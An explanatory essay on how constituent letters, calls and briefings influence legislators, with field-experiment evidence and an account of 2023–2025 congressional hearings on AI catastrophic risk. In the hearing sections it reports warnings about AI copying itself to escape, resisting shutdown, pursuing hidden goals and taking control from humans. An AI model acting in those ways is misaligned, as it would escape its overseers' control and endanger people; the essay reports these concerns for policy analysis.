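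Suppose a constituent writes: "I'm frightened by how fast AI is moving. Congress has to do something before it's too late." An intern would probably log this as "AI, general concern", a heading that might also cover deepfakes, lost jobs and data centres' electricity use. No one reading the mail report could tell that the writer was worried about human survival. The writer would get the office's standard letter on AI.

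Now suppose another constituent writes: "I manage the water treatment plant in your district. AI models that find software flaws could help someone shut it down. Please cosponsor H.R. 1234, which would require independent safety tests." (The bill is imaginary.) The intern can log this as "Pro H.R. 1234" and note the request to cosponsor. If the office has no position on the bill, the correspondent has to ask the legislative assistant for one, and the assistant may have to read the bill and might even call the plant.

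The second letter is better in nearly every way, but its bill number must be current, because after January 2027 a legislator can no longer act on a bill from the old Congress. The office may also count the letter in its log without recording the manager's reason.

Staff most want to know how an issue would affect the district, which is hard to explain in a letter about AI strategic risk because a danger to all of humanity threatens every district about equally. The water manager had to write about a smaller danger to give a local reason. An office that received a hundred such letters would learn that its constituents wanted safety tests, but might never learn that some of them feared losing control of AI altogether.

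### Why offices misjudge their districts

Members often badly misjudge what their constituents think, so letters can add to what they know. For *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites* (2017), Broockman and Skovron surveyed candidates for state legislatures in October 2014, and 1,803 of them, about 21%, replied. They asked each candidate what percentage of people in the district would agree with statements such as "Ban assault rifles." They then compared the guesses with the responses of 56,200 members of the public to the same statements.

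In the 2014 survey, politicians on average overestimated support for the conservative position on all seven issues. In the average district, 84% of people supported background checks for all gun sales, but the politicians guessed 48%. Support for banning assault rifles was 57%, and they guessed 39%. The gap was smaller for same-sex marriage, where support was 57% and they guessed 50%. Republicans' guesses were further off than Democrats', but Democrats still underestimated support for background checks by 32 points. Opposing candidates in the same district gave different guesses, so faulty polling cannot explain all of the error.

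Broockman and Skovron suspect that politicians were listening to an unrepresentative group. In 2008, Republican citizens were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their House member. Compared with the general public, gun owners were nearly twice as likely to contact officials, and National Rifle Association members were nearly four times as likely.

This is plausible but probably only part of the explanation. If opponents of background checks had written four times as often as supporters, the mail would still have been about 57% in favour, well above the politicians' guess. The partisan pattern has also changed since. In a 2025 survey of 1,001 adults, 25% of Democrats and 19% of Republicans said they had contacted a member in the past year (Neblo 2025, *The Future of Constituent Engagement*). Neblo thinks people exaggerate, and puts the real figure at about one in seven.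 People who make contact are more likely to have degrees.

Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues found similar mistakes among congressional staff. When asked about the minimum wage, the health care law, background checks, climate rules and infrastructure spending, staffers of both parties overestimated how conservative their constituents were. Staffers who relied more on conservative and business groups for information made larger errors. Staffers also tended to assume that constituents shared their own opinions. The political scientist Alexander Furnas has since found the same tendency among government officials, lobbyists and media figures, according to the Niskanen Center's *Elites Misperceive the Public*.

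On most bills, offices hear almost nothing from constituents. Staff then ask "stakeholders", people or groups with something to gain or lose, what they think. For an AI bill, the obvious stakeholders are AI companies and their trade associations. A few letters may therefore matter more on an issue that draws little mail than on a prominent one, because without them the office would hear only from organised groups. Neither study asked about AI, so they don't show which way members misjudge their constituents' views on it.

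### When effort no longer shows

Staff give weight to a personalised message partly because it takes time to write. Somebody who spends an hour on a letter probably cares about the subject and may remember it at the next election. This inference doesn't hold if the letter took only a minute to write.

Some advocacy tools already draft messages for constituents. The Center for AI Safety's *Reach Your Officials About AI* lets a visitor pick which offices to contact and which issues to highlight. The site then drafts a "personalized message", which the visitor can edit, and sends it on the visitor's behalf. A message sent unedited is effectively a form message, because someone else supplied the words and the reasons, but a staffer may not be able to tell.

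Language models can go further and word every letter differently. In 2020 Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell, tested whether legislators would notice that a machine had written such letters. They sent 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 state legislators on six issues, including guns, taxes and policing, according to The New Republic's *Here’s What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*. Students wrote half of the emails. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, wrote the rest, using a dozen of the students' letters as examples.

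Kreps and Kriner measured success by counting replies. In Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, they reason that a busy legislator would not answer a message that was "clearly robotic or nonsensical". Legislators answered 17.3% of the human-written letters and 15.4% of the machine-written ones, according to Causes, a civic news site. The rates were virtually identical for letters on gun control and health policy.

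A reply does not prove that anyone believed the letter or gave it any weight, since offices answer much of their mail with stock text. But GPT-3 was crude compared with the models of 2026, so whatever gap remained between its letters and human ones has probably closed. Address checks give offices some protection against fakes, because a forger would need the names and addresses of real constituents, but they don't stop real constituents from sending letters written by a machine.

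Elsewhere in government, too, AI-assisted submissions are usually drafted by a model and sent by a person. RadicalxChange's *Building the Canals Before the Flood* reports that this was true in nearly nine out of ten of the 84 documented cases of such submissions flooding public bodies, which came from eleven jurisdictions. In one case, supporters of a go-kart track in Sydney sent the city council 3,682 submissions about a planning application, compared with a previous record of 800.

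At first, AI drafting should help the campaigns that use it, because staff discount identical letters and AI can vary the wording. Once staff realise this is happening, they may discount all email, including letters that people wrote themselves. In the foundation's 2015 survey, 47% of staff already believed that most form-message campaigns went out without the constituents' knowledge or approval. Visits and town halls would then count for even more, which would favour people with free time and money for travel.

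However, more than 47% of the people in Neblo's survey who had not contacted Congress said it was too difficult or took too long. A drafting tool could enable them to write. An office that treats every machine-assisted letter as fake would dismiss some sincere opinions.

### Proposals for better listening

Witnesses at the December 2025 hearing wanted Congress to ask better questions instead of just counting answers. Noveck, New Jersey's chief AI strategist, argued that people asked "What do you think?" offer only general sentiment, while people asked "What evidence should we consider?" offer knowledge staff can use. She proposed that committees invite the public to suggest questions for witnesses and comment on particular sections of draft bills. AI tools would remove duplicates and group the rest by theme, and staff would choose what to pass on.

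In 2024, Brazil's Senate received 69,000 questions for 440 hearings, and Noveck reports that senators responded to about 90% of them. She also cites Madrid as a warning. Residents there submitted more than 28,000 proposals over seven years, and the city enacted one. Each proposal needed the support of 1% of the population, and nearly all fell short.

Noveck's idea suits AI policy well, because a committee could hear from engineers or biologists who know things that its members and company witnesses do not. But someone would still have to judge which submissions are right, because using an AI tool to group a thousand comments about model testing doesn't establish whether any of them are correct.

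Neblo, a political scientist at Ohio State University, proposed deliberative town halls, in which a member invites a random sample of constituents to discuss one issue online. In the Committee on House Administration's account of the hearing, he said that the average constituent "does not want to yell at you" and often has not made up their mind. Inviting constituents at random addresses the problem that the usual callers are unrepresentative. In past sessions, 94% of participants said the meetings were very valuable for democracy. But town halls take up a member's time, and an evening spent on AI can't be spent on another issue, such as housing.

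RadicalxChange, a group that promotes new democratic methods, wants five to ten House offices to try software for finding views shared by people who otherwise disagree. Ten thousand copies of one opinion would count as a single view. This would stop form messages from crowding out everything else, but it would also hide how many people sincerely hold an opinion, which a member facing re-election will want to know. A language model can also invent varied fake constituents almost as easily as identical ones. The group relies on checks of where messages come from to guard against this.

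A more radical idea is to let AI agents speak for people in policy discussions. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 746 participants, who had to divide a budget between AI safety priorities. They preferred having their own agent in the discussion to giving their views to a single AI model that decided alone, but most would rather have taken part themselves. In separate simulations, agents had more influence over the result when they were instructed to write longer messages or cooperate less.

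## Field experiments on letters, calls and briefings

Field experiments can measure how letters affect legislators' votes, while surveys of congressional staff record what staffers believe, or are willing to say, about letters. Researchers pick some legislators at random, arrange for constituents to contact them about a bill, leave the rest alone and compare how the two groups vote. Because the groups otherwise differ only by chance, a large gap in their votes probably comes from the messages. Researchers can't make this comparison for the telegrams of 1945 and 1946.

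Only a handful of field experiments have tested the effects of letters, calls or briefings on legislators, and almost all took place in US state legislatures. One concerned AI policy, but it measured whether legislators' offices engaged with an email, not how legislators voted.

### Emails in New Hampshire, calls in Michigan

Daniel Bergan of Michigan State University worked with Clean Air Works for New Hampshire, a coalition that wanted smoke-free workplaces. Magee (2020), in *Experiments in Advocacy*, reports that Bergan randomly divided 120 of the state's 424 legislators into two groups and that the coalition's software sent supporters' emails to only one group. The contacted legislators received about three emails each, according to Michael Dickens's *Writing Your Representatives*. Bergan compared the groups on two pivotal votes and, in *Ask the expert* (2023), puts the effect at 20 percentage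 points. If half the legislators would have voted yes without the emails, about 70% would have done so with them.

Three emails is very few, but a member of the New Hampshire House represents only about 3,000 people and may hear from none of them on most bills.

The estimate is imprecise. Suppose Bergan split the 120 evenly and half would have voted yes anyway. Chance alone would then produce a gap of at least 18 points in either direction about one time in twenty, and the plausible range around his estimate would be roughly 2 to 38 points. Adjusting for party and past votes would narrow this range somewhat.

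In 2011 Bergan and Richard Cole ran an experiment on constituent phone calls with all 148 members of the Michigan legislature. A health charity was campaigning for Matt's Safe School Law, a bill that would require public schools to adopt anti-bullying policies. A consulting firm called constituents, read them a short description of the bill and asked if they would urge their legislator to support it. The firm connected those who agreed to the legislator's office. It aimed for 22, 33 or 65 calls to each legislator, depending on the treatment group, and none to those in the control group.

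The calls raised support on the final vote by 11 to 12 percentage points, according to Bergan. Legislators assigned 65 calls were no more likely to vote yes than those assigned 22. Bergan and Cole also detected no difference in the effect by party, gender or how competitive the district was, but with 148 legislators they could have detected only very large differences. The bill passed both chambers by wide margins and would have passed without the calls.

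Bergan had expected calls to work better than emails. His *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009) cited polls in which legislators said they paid more attention to phone calls and visits. The estimated effect of calls in Michigan was smaller than that of emails in New Hampshire, but both estimates are too imprecise to show which method works better.

A third experiment, by the political scientist Alan Yan in 2020, gives weaker support. According to *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023), Yan found some evidence that phone calls from constituents made state legislators more likely to support an interest group's bill, while calls from the group's own staff did not. Jeff Smith, a former Missouri state senator, found that constituent contacts seemed to affect legislation, while campaign contributions had no significant effect. But he did not assign contacts at random,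 and people may prefer to write to legislators who already agree with them.

Legislators' votes generally do not follow local opinion very closely. Matsusaka (2025) examined 4,192 votes by individual legislators on 33 laws in 10 states and found that legislators voted with the majority in their district 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Their own ideology explained their votes much better than their constituents' views did, and neither media attention nor competitive elections reliably brought votes closer to local opinion. A few calls are therefore unlikely to move most legislators on most bills, though they could move those who have no strong view on a minor bill.

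### Telling legislators what their district thinks

In 2008 the political scientists Daniel Butler and David Nickerson tested what happens when legislators learn the opinion of their whole district, rather than of individual callers. They surveyed 10,690 New Mexico residents about several spending plans that the governor had put to a special session of the legislature that summer. They then sent a random half of 70 state legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with local opinion.

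Legislators talk to each other, so some in the control group may also have heard about the survey. In 2014 the political scientist Alexander Coppock reanalysed the votes to account for this and concluded that the true effect was nearly twice as large as first estimated. In *Information Spillovers*, Coppock (2016) traced that result to a coding error and, after fixing it, found that the experiment was too small to detect such spillovers. The original finding still stands, but it comes from a few dozen people in one short session.

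In a much larger study, *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials* (2021), Kalla and Porter ran two experiments inviting the offices of 2,346 sitting legislators to look up accurate figures on local opinion. According to PoliSciData, uptake was 11% in one experiment and 2.3% in the other. Those who looked were no more accurate afterwards. In *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites* (2018), Kalla concluded that most state legislators "do not care about learning public opinion".

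That goes further than the evidence. A busy office may ignore an unexpected link to a data site for many reasons, including fear of spam. The New Mexico legislators received the figures directly, and the figures were about proposals they were going to vote on. Anyone with a good local poll on AI should probably put the number in the letter and send it when a vote is near.

Legislators also discount people who disagree with them. Bergan describes a newer survey in which he and two colleagues showed elected local officials an imaginary email about raising the minimum wage. Officials who disagreed with the writer rated the writer lower on all five qualities surveyed, including sincerity and understanding of the issue. Citing a study improved their view of the writer's understanding more than claiming to have "read a lot about" the subject did, and it had no detectable drawback. This is a reason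 for constituents to cite a source when writing to a sceptical legislator about AI, though the officials were only rating the writer and no vote was at stake.

### Briefings by lobbyists and staff

Lobbyists' briefings did worse than constituents' calls. Camp and colleagues ran four experiments, one in a southern state and three in a northeastern one, with three lobbyists who already had good relationships in those legislatures. Each lobbyist gave randomly chosen legislators facts about pending proposals. A typical one-page handout explained what a college grant programme did, how much money it lacked and how many jobs it had helped to create. The researchers measured public support by counting cosponsorships (legislators adding their names to a bill as supporters) or Twitter posts. The ranges in the table are calculated from the standard errors the researchers reported.

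| Date | Who gave the information, and how | Legislators | Subject | Measure of support | Effect in percentage points (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | Citizen advocate, in person | 81 | 16 veterans' bills | Cosponsorship | −1.2 (−5.3 to 2.9) |
| May 2016 | College's lobbyist, by email | 210 | 2 education budget items | Tweets | −1.4 (−4.1 to 1.3) |
| January 2017 | Same lobbyist, by email and post | 206 | Same 2 items | Tweets | −0.9 (−4.2 to 2.4) |
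| March 2018 | Trade association president, by email | 196 | Student aid | Tweets | 0 (nobody tweeted) |

The 2018 experiment provides almost no evidence, because no legislator in either group tweeted. In the two earlier experiments, fewer than 4% did. A lobbyist could have changed many legislators' minds without any of them posting about it.

The 2016 experiment with veterans' bills is a better test. The advocate, himself a disabled veteran, met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him but had no visible effect. Camp and colleagues conclude that the same information was influential when a staffer for the legislature's Veterans' Caucus gave it to other legislators.

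Their numbers support this only weakly. Legislators supported 26.7% of the bills the staffer briefed them on, compared with 16.3% in the control group. But the staffer happened to get more of the popular bills. Adjusting for this reduces the effect to 4 percentage points, with a range of about −2 to 10, so it may be zero. The difference between the staffer and the advocate is about 5 points, which could also be due to chance.

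*How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer 2018) provides stronger evidence, from an experiment in the same legislature a year earlier. Zelizer told the Niskanen Center, in *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, that he had met about 75 legislators on behalf of a caucus. He had prepared briefings on 16 bills and picked four at random for each legislator. Nearly 10% of legislators cosponsored a typical veterans' bill, and a briefing raised the figure by about 5 percentage points. Camp and colleagues write that the same staffer took part in both years, so the "staffer" was apparently Zelizer, then a doctoral student. An ordinary caucus employee might be more or less persuasive.

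Zelizer's dissertation, *Legislating while Learning* (2018), found that briefings worked best on bills a legislator was already inclined to support. They seem to have made legislators more confident in positions they already leaned towards, and seldom to have converted opponents. Legislators also took cues from close colleagues, and a briefing and a cue together raised support by more than the sum of their separate effects. Someone with limited time to brief legislators on AI might therefore do best to start with sympathetic members whose colleagues listen to them.

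### Why the results differ

Camp and colleagues' preferred explanation is that legislators find a nonpartisan staffer more credible than an advocate, because the staffer has little to gain from a bill and the advocate plainly wants it to pass. This is sensible, but it depends on the shaky comparison above.

It also doesn't explain why callers in Michigan, who wanted their bill to pass just as much, had an effect. The most likely reason is that they supplied a different kind of information. A constituent's call contains few facts about bullying, but it shows the legislator that a voter is paying attention, which the lobbyists' handouts didn't do. The experiments also measured different outcomes. A legislator who attends a vote has to choose yes or no, so a slight preference can decide it. Cosponsoring and tweeting are optional, and a slight preference may not be enough to prompt either.

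Dickens objects that the lobbyists contacted each legislator only once or twice, although lobbying is supposed to work through long relationships. Because the lobbyists also had relationships with legislators in the control group, the experiments measured the effect of an extra briefing, not the effect of the relationship itself. The bills were also nearly finished, and Camp and colleagues accept that lobbyists may have more influence earlier, when someone is choosing a bill's subject or writing its text.

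The setting may matter too. Camp and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Christian Grose and others in which lobbying legislators' staff raised the legislators' public support for an education budget item by 12 points, but only when the lobbyist took the staffer to dinner. The same pitch in the capitol building had no effect.

Finally, the larger results may be partly flukes. Camp and colleagues mention the "piranha problem", the statistical argument that many large and independent influences cannot all act on the same behaviour. If three emails, a dinner and a district poll each reliably moved votes by 12 to 20 points, and party leaders, donors and newspapers did the same, legislators' votes would be hard to predict, but ideology predicts them fairly well. So most of these effects must be smaller than estimated, or confined to unusual bills.

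### The experiment on AI policy

For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email state legislators' offices about AI policy. Some offices got a story, some got expert information, and a control group got only background on the think tank. Expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%. Offices engaged as much with ethical arguments as with economic ones. Engagement was greater in more professional legislatures and in states with less experience of AI.

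This is statistically the most robust of the experiments. Schiff and Schiff contacted more than 7,300 offices and registered their plan in advance, so they couldn't choose the most favorable analysis afterwards. But engagement means steps such as clicking a link, and the percentages are relative. If 5 offices in 100 would have engaged anyway, a 28% increase raises that to between 6 and 7. The result shows that an email can get a little attention for AI from legislators who have given it little thought, but not what they would do about a warning of catastrophe.

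### Who gets a meeting

Briefings can only influence officials who agree to them. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman studied access to officials in an experiment published in 2016, one of the few conducted in the US Congress itself. A grassroots group emailed 191 congressional offices to ask for meetings, and each email described the attendees, at random, as either "local constituents" or "local campaign donors". Magee reports that senior policymakers made themselves available three to four times more often when they expected donors.

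Earlier experiments by Michelle Chin and colleagues had seemed more reassuring. In the first, 69 House schedulers and senior staffers filled in a mock diary from a pile of requests. They clearly favored constituents but gave no advantage to people linked to a political action committee, a body that raises money for candidates. A follow-up with 96 staffers produced much the same result.

The staffers knew that researchers were watching, so they had a reason to choose the constituent. The offices in Kalla and Broockman's experiment thought the requests were ordinary. The findings may also be compatible, since a constituent can do better than a stranger and still do much worse than a constituent who has donated. On AI, the advantage donors have favours company executives and wealthy supporters of AI safety over everyone else.

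The sender's name also affects whether legislators reply. Butler and Broockman sent 4,859 emails asking state legislators for help registering to vote. Legislators answered 60.5% of emails from "Jake Mueller" and 55.3% of emails from "DeShawn Jackson".

### From state bills to AI in Congress

In New Hampshire and Michigan, the bill was already written, a vote was coming, and constituents asked legislators to vote yes. Many letters about AI have no bill to refer to, so a legislator who reads one may become more worried but has no vote to change. This difference makes it a mistake to expect a 12-point effect from a letter to Congress about AI strategic risk. No experiment has measured whether letters make legislators better informed about a danger or more convinced of it.

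National politicians are also harder to reach. A Michigan House member represents about 91,000 people and a US House member about 760,000. Bergan thinks a handful of calls was enough in Michigan because state legislators rarely hear from constituents on most issues. Members of Congress get thousands of messages a week.

School bullying was an obscure issue on which the parties had no settled positions, although some Republicans disliked the bill. Bergan expects smaller effects on more publicised and polarised subjects, and AI may be becoming one. *How new issues become polarized* (2025) draws on a survey of 129 state legislators and on legislative debates in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois to examine how a new issue can become partisan. It notes that early AI policymaking looked bipartisan. *Talking to Congress*, a review written for would-be campaigners, advises contacting undecided legislators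 with small constituencies, which would make a US senator with firm views on AI close to the worst choice.

The Michigan callers faced little organised opposition, but AI companies and their trade associations can hire lobbyists and mobilise constituents of their own. An experiment in which only one side contacts legislators cannot show what happens when both do.

Publication bias makes the problem worse, because journals prefer results that chance is unlikely to explain. On the rough figures above, an experiment the size of New Hampshire's must find a gap of about 18 points to meet that standard. If the true effect of the emails was 5 points, the experiment could meet it only by greatly overestimating the effect, and a more accurate result might not have been published. Nobody knows how many campaigns have run similar tests and found nothing. Some null results do get published, including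 four by Camp and colleagues. Nobody appears to have repeated either of Bergan's experiments in Congress.

### The price of a changed vote

Even the full Michigan effect would rarely change the outcome of a vote. Suppose 20 members of the US House are undecided on an AI bill and constituents contact all of them. The expected gain is 20 × 0.12 = 2.4 votes if each contact has a 12-point effect, or one vote if the effect is 5 points. The calls would typically matter only if the bill was otherwise going to fall two or three votes short of the 218 it needs when all 435 members vote. The House passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 so easily that 20 members could have switched sides without changing the result. Two votes matter more in a committee, where a few dozen members decide.

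Dickens estimated how many messages it takes, on average, to change an outcome. His median estimate is 17,000 for the Michigan legislature (90% range: 6,200 to 130,000) and 2.2 million for Congress (90% range: 810,000 to 17 million). He calls his belief that such campaigns are cost-effective "weakly-to-moderately-held".

The estimate combines the number of legislators, the effect of each message on one legislator's vote, and the chance that a small shift in votes flips the result, which he took from congressional voting records. In a simplified form:

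messages needed = legislators ÷ (points gained per message × chance that a one-point shift flips the outcome)

(Dickens's written summary multiplies by the number of legislators where it should divide. One message reaches one legislator, so in a bigger legislature it moves the total by less.)

In Michigan, 22 calls produced a 12-point shift, or about 0.55 points per call. With 148 legislators, a total of 17,000 messages implies about a 1.6% chance that a one-point shift flips the outcome, since 148 ÷ (0.55 × 0.016) is roughly 17,000. Dickens says he used smaller effects than the experiments found, to be cautious, so the chance in his own model must be higher, about 3.2% if he halved the effect. Either figure seems reasonable for a legislature in which most votes aren't close.

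The estimate's weakest assumption is that every message adds the same amount. The Michigan experiment suggests otherwise, because 65 calls had no more effect than 22. Dividing the 12 points by 65 instead of 22 raises the estimate from 17,000 messages to about 50,000. If five calls would have worked as well as 22, which nobody tested, the estimate falls to about 4,000. The experiment is compatible with all three numbers. A campaign would do better to send a few messages to each of many undecided legislators than to send many to one.

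Dickens's scaling from Michigan to Congress also has a problem. He says he scaled up by population and then doubled the result because Congress gets more attention. The United States has about 34 times as many people as Michigan, so this method gives 17,000 × 34 × 2, or about 1.2 million, but his figure is 2.2 million. That figure would follow from a state of about 5 million people, so he may have used a different "medium-sized" state for this step. Using Michigan's population would nearly halve the price, though the difference is small next to his range.

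State population is a doubtful guide. Legislators hear from their own districts, and a Michigan House district has about thirty times as many people as a New Hampshire one. So it looks like a coincidence that, as Dickens notes, Michigan has seven times New Hampshire's population and its campaign used about seven times as many messages per legislator.

Divided evenly among the 535 members of Congress, 2.2 million messages would be about 4,100 each, or ten days of ordinary mail. Dickens warns against using the 2.2 million figure as a campaign target, since the model covers only campaigns of normal size. He prefers to say that 19,000 messages would give a 1% chance of changing a vote in Congress.

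Dickens also estimates the cost in dollars by valuing volunteers' time, which comes to about $26 a message. The median cost of changing an outcome is then $440,000 in Michigan, $3.1 million in California and $58 million in Congress, with a range of $4 million to $500 million for Congress. He thinks he would pay $58 million for a federal version of SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, but he doesn't consider it an obvious choice.

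The price leaves out the expense of bringing a bill to a vote, which most bills in Congress never reach, and of getting a federal law through both chambers and past the president. But a message may also help in ways the model leaves out, such as by persuading a member to cosponsor a bill or ask a question at a hearing. The comparison between states and Congress is more useful than any single figure. Influence looks much cheaper in a state capitol, as long as Congress leaves states free to pass AI laws.

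### A talk about extinction, with no control group

The nearest thing to a test of whether a briefing on AI strategic risk convinces people is a public lecture. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book on superintelligence he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for 13 minutes, and then Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes. The audience had 13 minutes for questions.

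In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) gave the audience the same anonymous survey before and after the event. It asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed the survey both times.

Their median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, but the average rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (61%) did not change their answer. Nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject raised their answer and none lowered it, while two of the ten who called themselves experts lowered theirs and none raised it. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%.

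Kestin and Soares calculate that chance is very unlikely to explain the overall rise. But their test cannot separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of everything else that happened in that hour. A control group could have helped. Some people may have answered differently only because they had already thought about the question once. Others may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker, even on an anonymous form. Some of the 40 people who took only the first survey may have left because they were unimpressed. Nobody checked whether the new opinions lasted a week.

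The audience was also unlike typical voters. They had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and their median answer at the start was 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. Legislators differ from both the audience and typical voters because they have to weigh a warning against other demands on their time and votes.

An organisation that briefs politicians could run a better test without much difficulty. It could put their names in random order, brief the first half, ask both halves the same questions a month later, and then brief the rest. ControlAI, a campaign group, counts how many of the British parliamentarians it meets go on to support its campaign. With this test, it could estimate how many would have done so without a meeting.

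## Hearings, closed forums and staff meetings in Washington, 2023–2025

In the spring and summer of 2023, members of Congress first heard at length that AI might cause a catastrophe. OpenAI had released ChatGPT the previous November, and both parties wanted to understand it. Over the next two years, members and staffers heard the warning in public hearings, closed forums and private meetings, and many took it seriously. Yet by the end of 2025, Congress had passed no law requiring developers of frontier AI to guard against catastrophe.

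### The Senate hearings of May and July 2023

On 16 May 2023 a Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive; Christina Montgomery of IBM; and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for criticising the AI industry. Thirteen senators attended. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the hearing, opened it by playing a speech written by ChatGPT and read in a computer-generated imitation of his voice.

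Extinction came up almost by accident in the hearing recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's official transcript, *Oversight of A.I* (2024). Blumenthal read out an old remark of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He then suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs", and Altman talked about jobs. Marcus then told the senators that unemployment was probably not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had not said what was. Altman responded that he feared his industry would "cause significant harm to the world" and that this could happen in many ways. He did not mention extinction or explain how the harm might come about.

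Most senators asked about more immediate problems. Marsha Blackburn asked who would pay country singers whose songs had been used to train a model, and Amy Klobuchar worried about false information about polling places. The Hill reported that Republicans and Democrats asked largely similar questions. John Kennedy of Louisiana came closest to discussing catastrophe when he told the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might kill everyone, and to name two or three reforms in plain English. Altman proposed an agency to license the most capable models, safety tests (such as whether a model could copy itself and escape), and independent audits.

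Lindsey Graham, a Republican, liked licences and compared AI to nuclear power plants. Montgomery preferred to rely on existing regulators. Mazie Hirono, a Democrat, could not picture how licensing would work for something so vast. Marcus guessed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental tasks, might be 50 years away. Altman then said he wanted licences mainly for AGI, not for the models available at the time.

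Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including all three witnesses at the subcommittee's next hearing, on 25 July: Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

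Russell, in his *Written Testimony*, asked how people could keep power forever over machines that would become more powerful than them. A language model learns to imitate human writing, and people write in pursuit of goals such as persuading or selling. The model may therefore pick up goals of its own, which nobody knows how to inspect. Alan Turing had predicted in 1951 that machines would at some stage take control. Russell compared humanity's reaction to sending an out-of-office reply to an email from aliens announcing their arrival. People were now paying attention, and governments could act while that lasted.

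Russell thought that bigger models alone would probably not produce AGI and that several breakthroughs were still missing. But he reminded senators that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933, and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next morning.

Blumenthal's language had changed a great deal in the ten weeks since the May hearing. According to a law firm's summary, Crowell's *The Future is Here* (2023), he now spoke of machines that might copy themselves or resist being turned off, and said the future was "not science fiction or fantasy". The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023) commended the senators for a substantive discussion of existential risk, though the Center lobbied for AI safety laws and so was inclined to approve. Blumenthal still rejected a pause in AI development, which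 he thought would never happen in the middle of a gold rush.

By July Blumenthal was informed and apparently convinced, but he had no usable proposal. Russell admitted that nobody knew how to write a safety rule that would ban only the systems that threaten human existence. He suggested rules about behaviour that regulators could observe, such as removing from the market any model that helps people make biological weapons. In September Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, published a framework that included a licensing body for advanced models, but it never became law.

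### Schumer's closed forums

Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, thought ordinary hearings were too slow for AI. Between September and December 2023, he and three colleagues from both parties held nine "AI Insight Forums", closed to reporters and the public. More than 60 senators came to the first, where the guests included Altman, Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg. Schumer asked whether the government should play a role in regulating AI, and every guest raised a hand. Hawley and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren objected to senators hearing from billionaires in private.

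Schumer devoted the eighth forum to "doomsday scenarios". In his *Written statement*, Malo Bourgon (2023) warned senators that human extinction was the most likely outcome if developers built smarter-than-human AI before learning how to make its goals match people's. Bourgon headed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Californian nonprofit whose president later gave the Harvard talk on extinction.

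Bourgon argued that once programmers automate a mental task such as chess, machines soon pass the best humans at it. He expected the same with science, persuasion and strategies for gaining power. Developers also "grow" their systems by training them instead of designing each part, so they can't look inside a system to check what it is aiming for. Bourgon said existing models posed no existential threat, but systems in the near future might.

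Bourgon asked Congress to start a registry of advanced AI chips, with their owners, locations and uses, and to pay for better enforcement of export controls. He also asked it to let a federal institute halt development in an emergency and to require companies to test for dangerous capabilities. He noted that President Biden's recent executive order made companies report the results of safety tests but did not clearly oblige them to run any, which gave them a reason not to test. In the long term, he wanted an international coalition whose members would not build smarter-than-human AI until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe.

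In May 2024, after nine forums with more than 150 guests, Schumer's group published a "roadmap". The group called for $32 billion a year for AI research outside defence. On severe risks, it mostly encouraged the Senate's committees to work out when the government should require tests before a model's release, although Schumer had thought those committees too slow.

### Wasil's meetings with staffers

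Akash Wasil, who worked on policy at the Center for AI Safety, held 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staffers in May and June 2023, around the time senators questioned Altman. He later described the meetings under a pen name in a dialogue, Orpheus and hath's *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*.

Wasil got the meetings by sending a short mass email to staffers who handled technology. It mentioned his employer and a response he was drafting to a federal request for comments on AI. He was surprised by how many people answered. He had little policy experience and thinks the same email on another subject would have got far fewer meetings. He mostly met legislative assistants and correspondents. Two of them introduced him to their members of Congress.

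The typical staffer had many priorities and no time to study AI. Some asked what a large language model was and how many companies were building frontier AI. Others asked about deepfakes, or how to regulate without stifling innovation or losing to China. Wasil had expected people to laugh at the idea that AI could cause human extinction, but few did. Many seemed worried but had no plans to act, and their attitude was "I'm glad someone else is thinking about this".

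In about a tenth of the offices, staffers told him the member was very interested and might introduce or help lead a bill. Many asked if he had draft legislation for the licensing scheme he was describing, but he did not. He counts about four staffers who cared a lot about extinction and were well placed to help with a law. He thinks finding them was probably most of what the trip achieved.

These are Wasil's own impressions, and he points out that staffers are polite to everyone. Still, they are a useful measure of what a briefing achieves. He informed dozens of offices, but fewer than one meeting in ten produced a strong ally.

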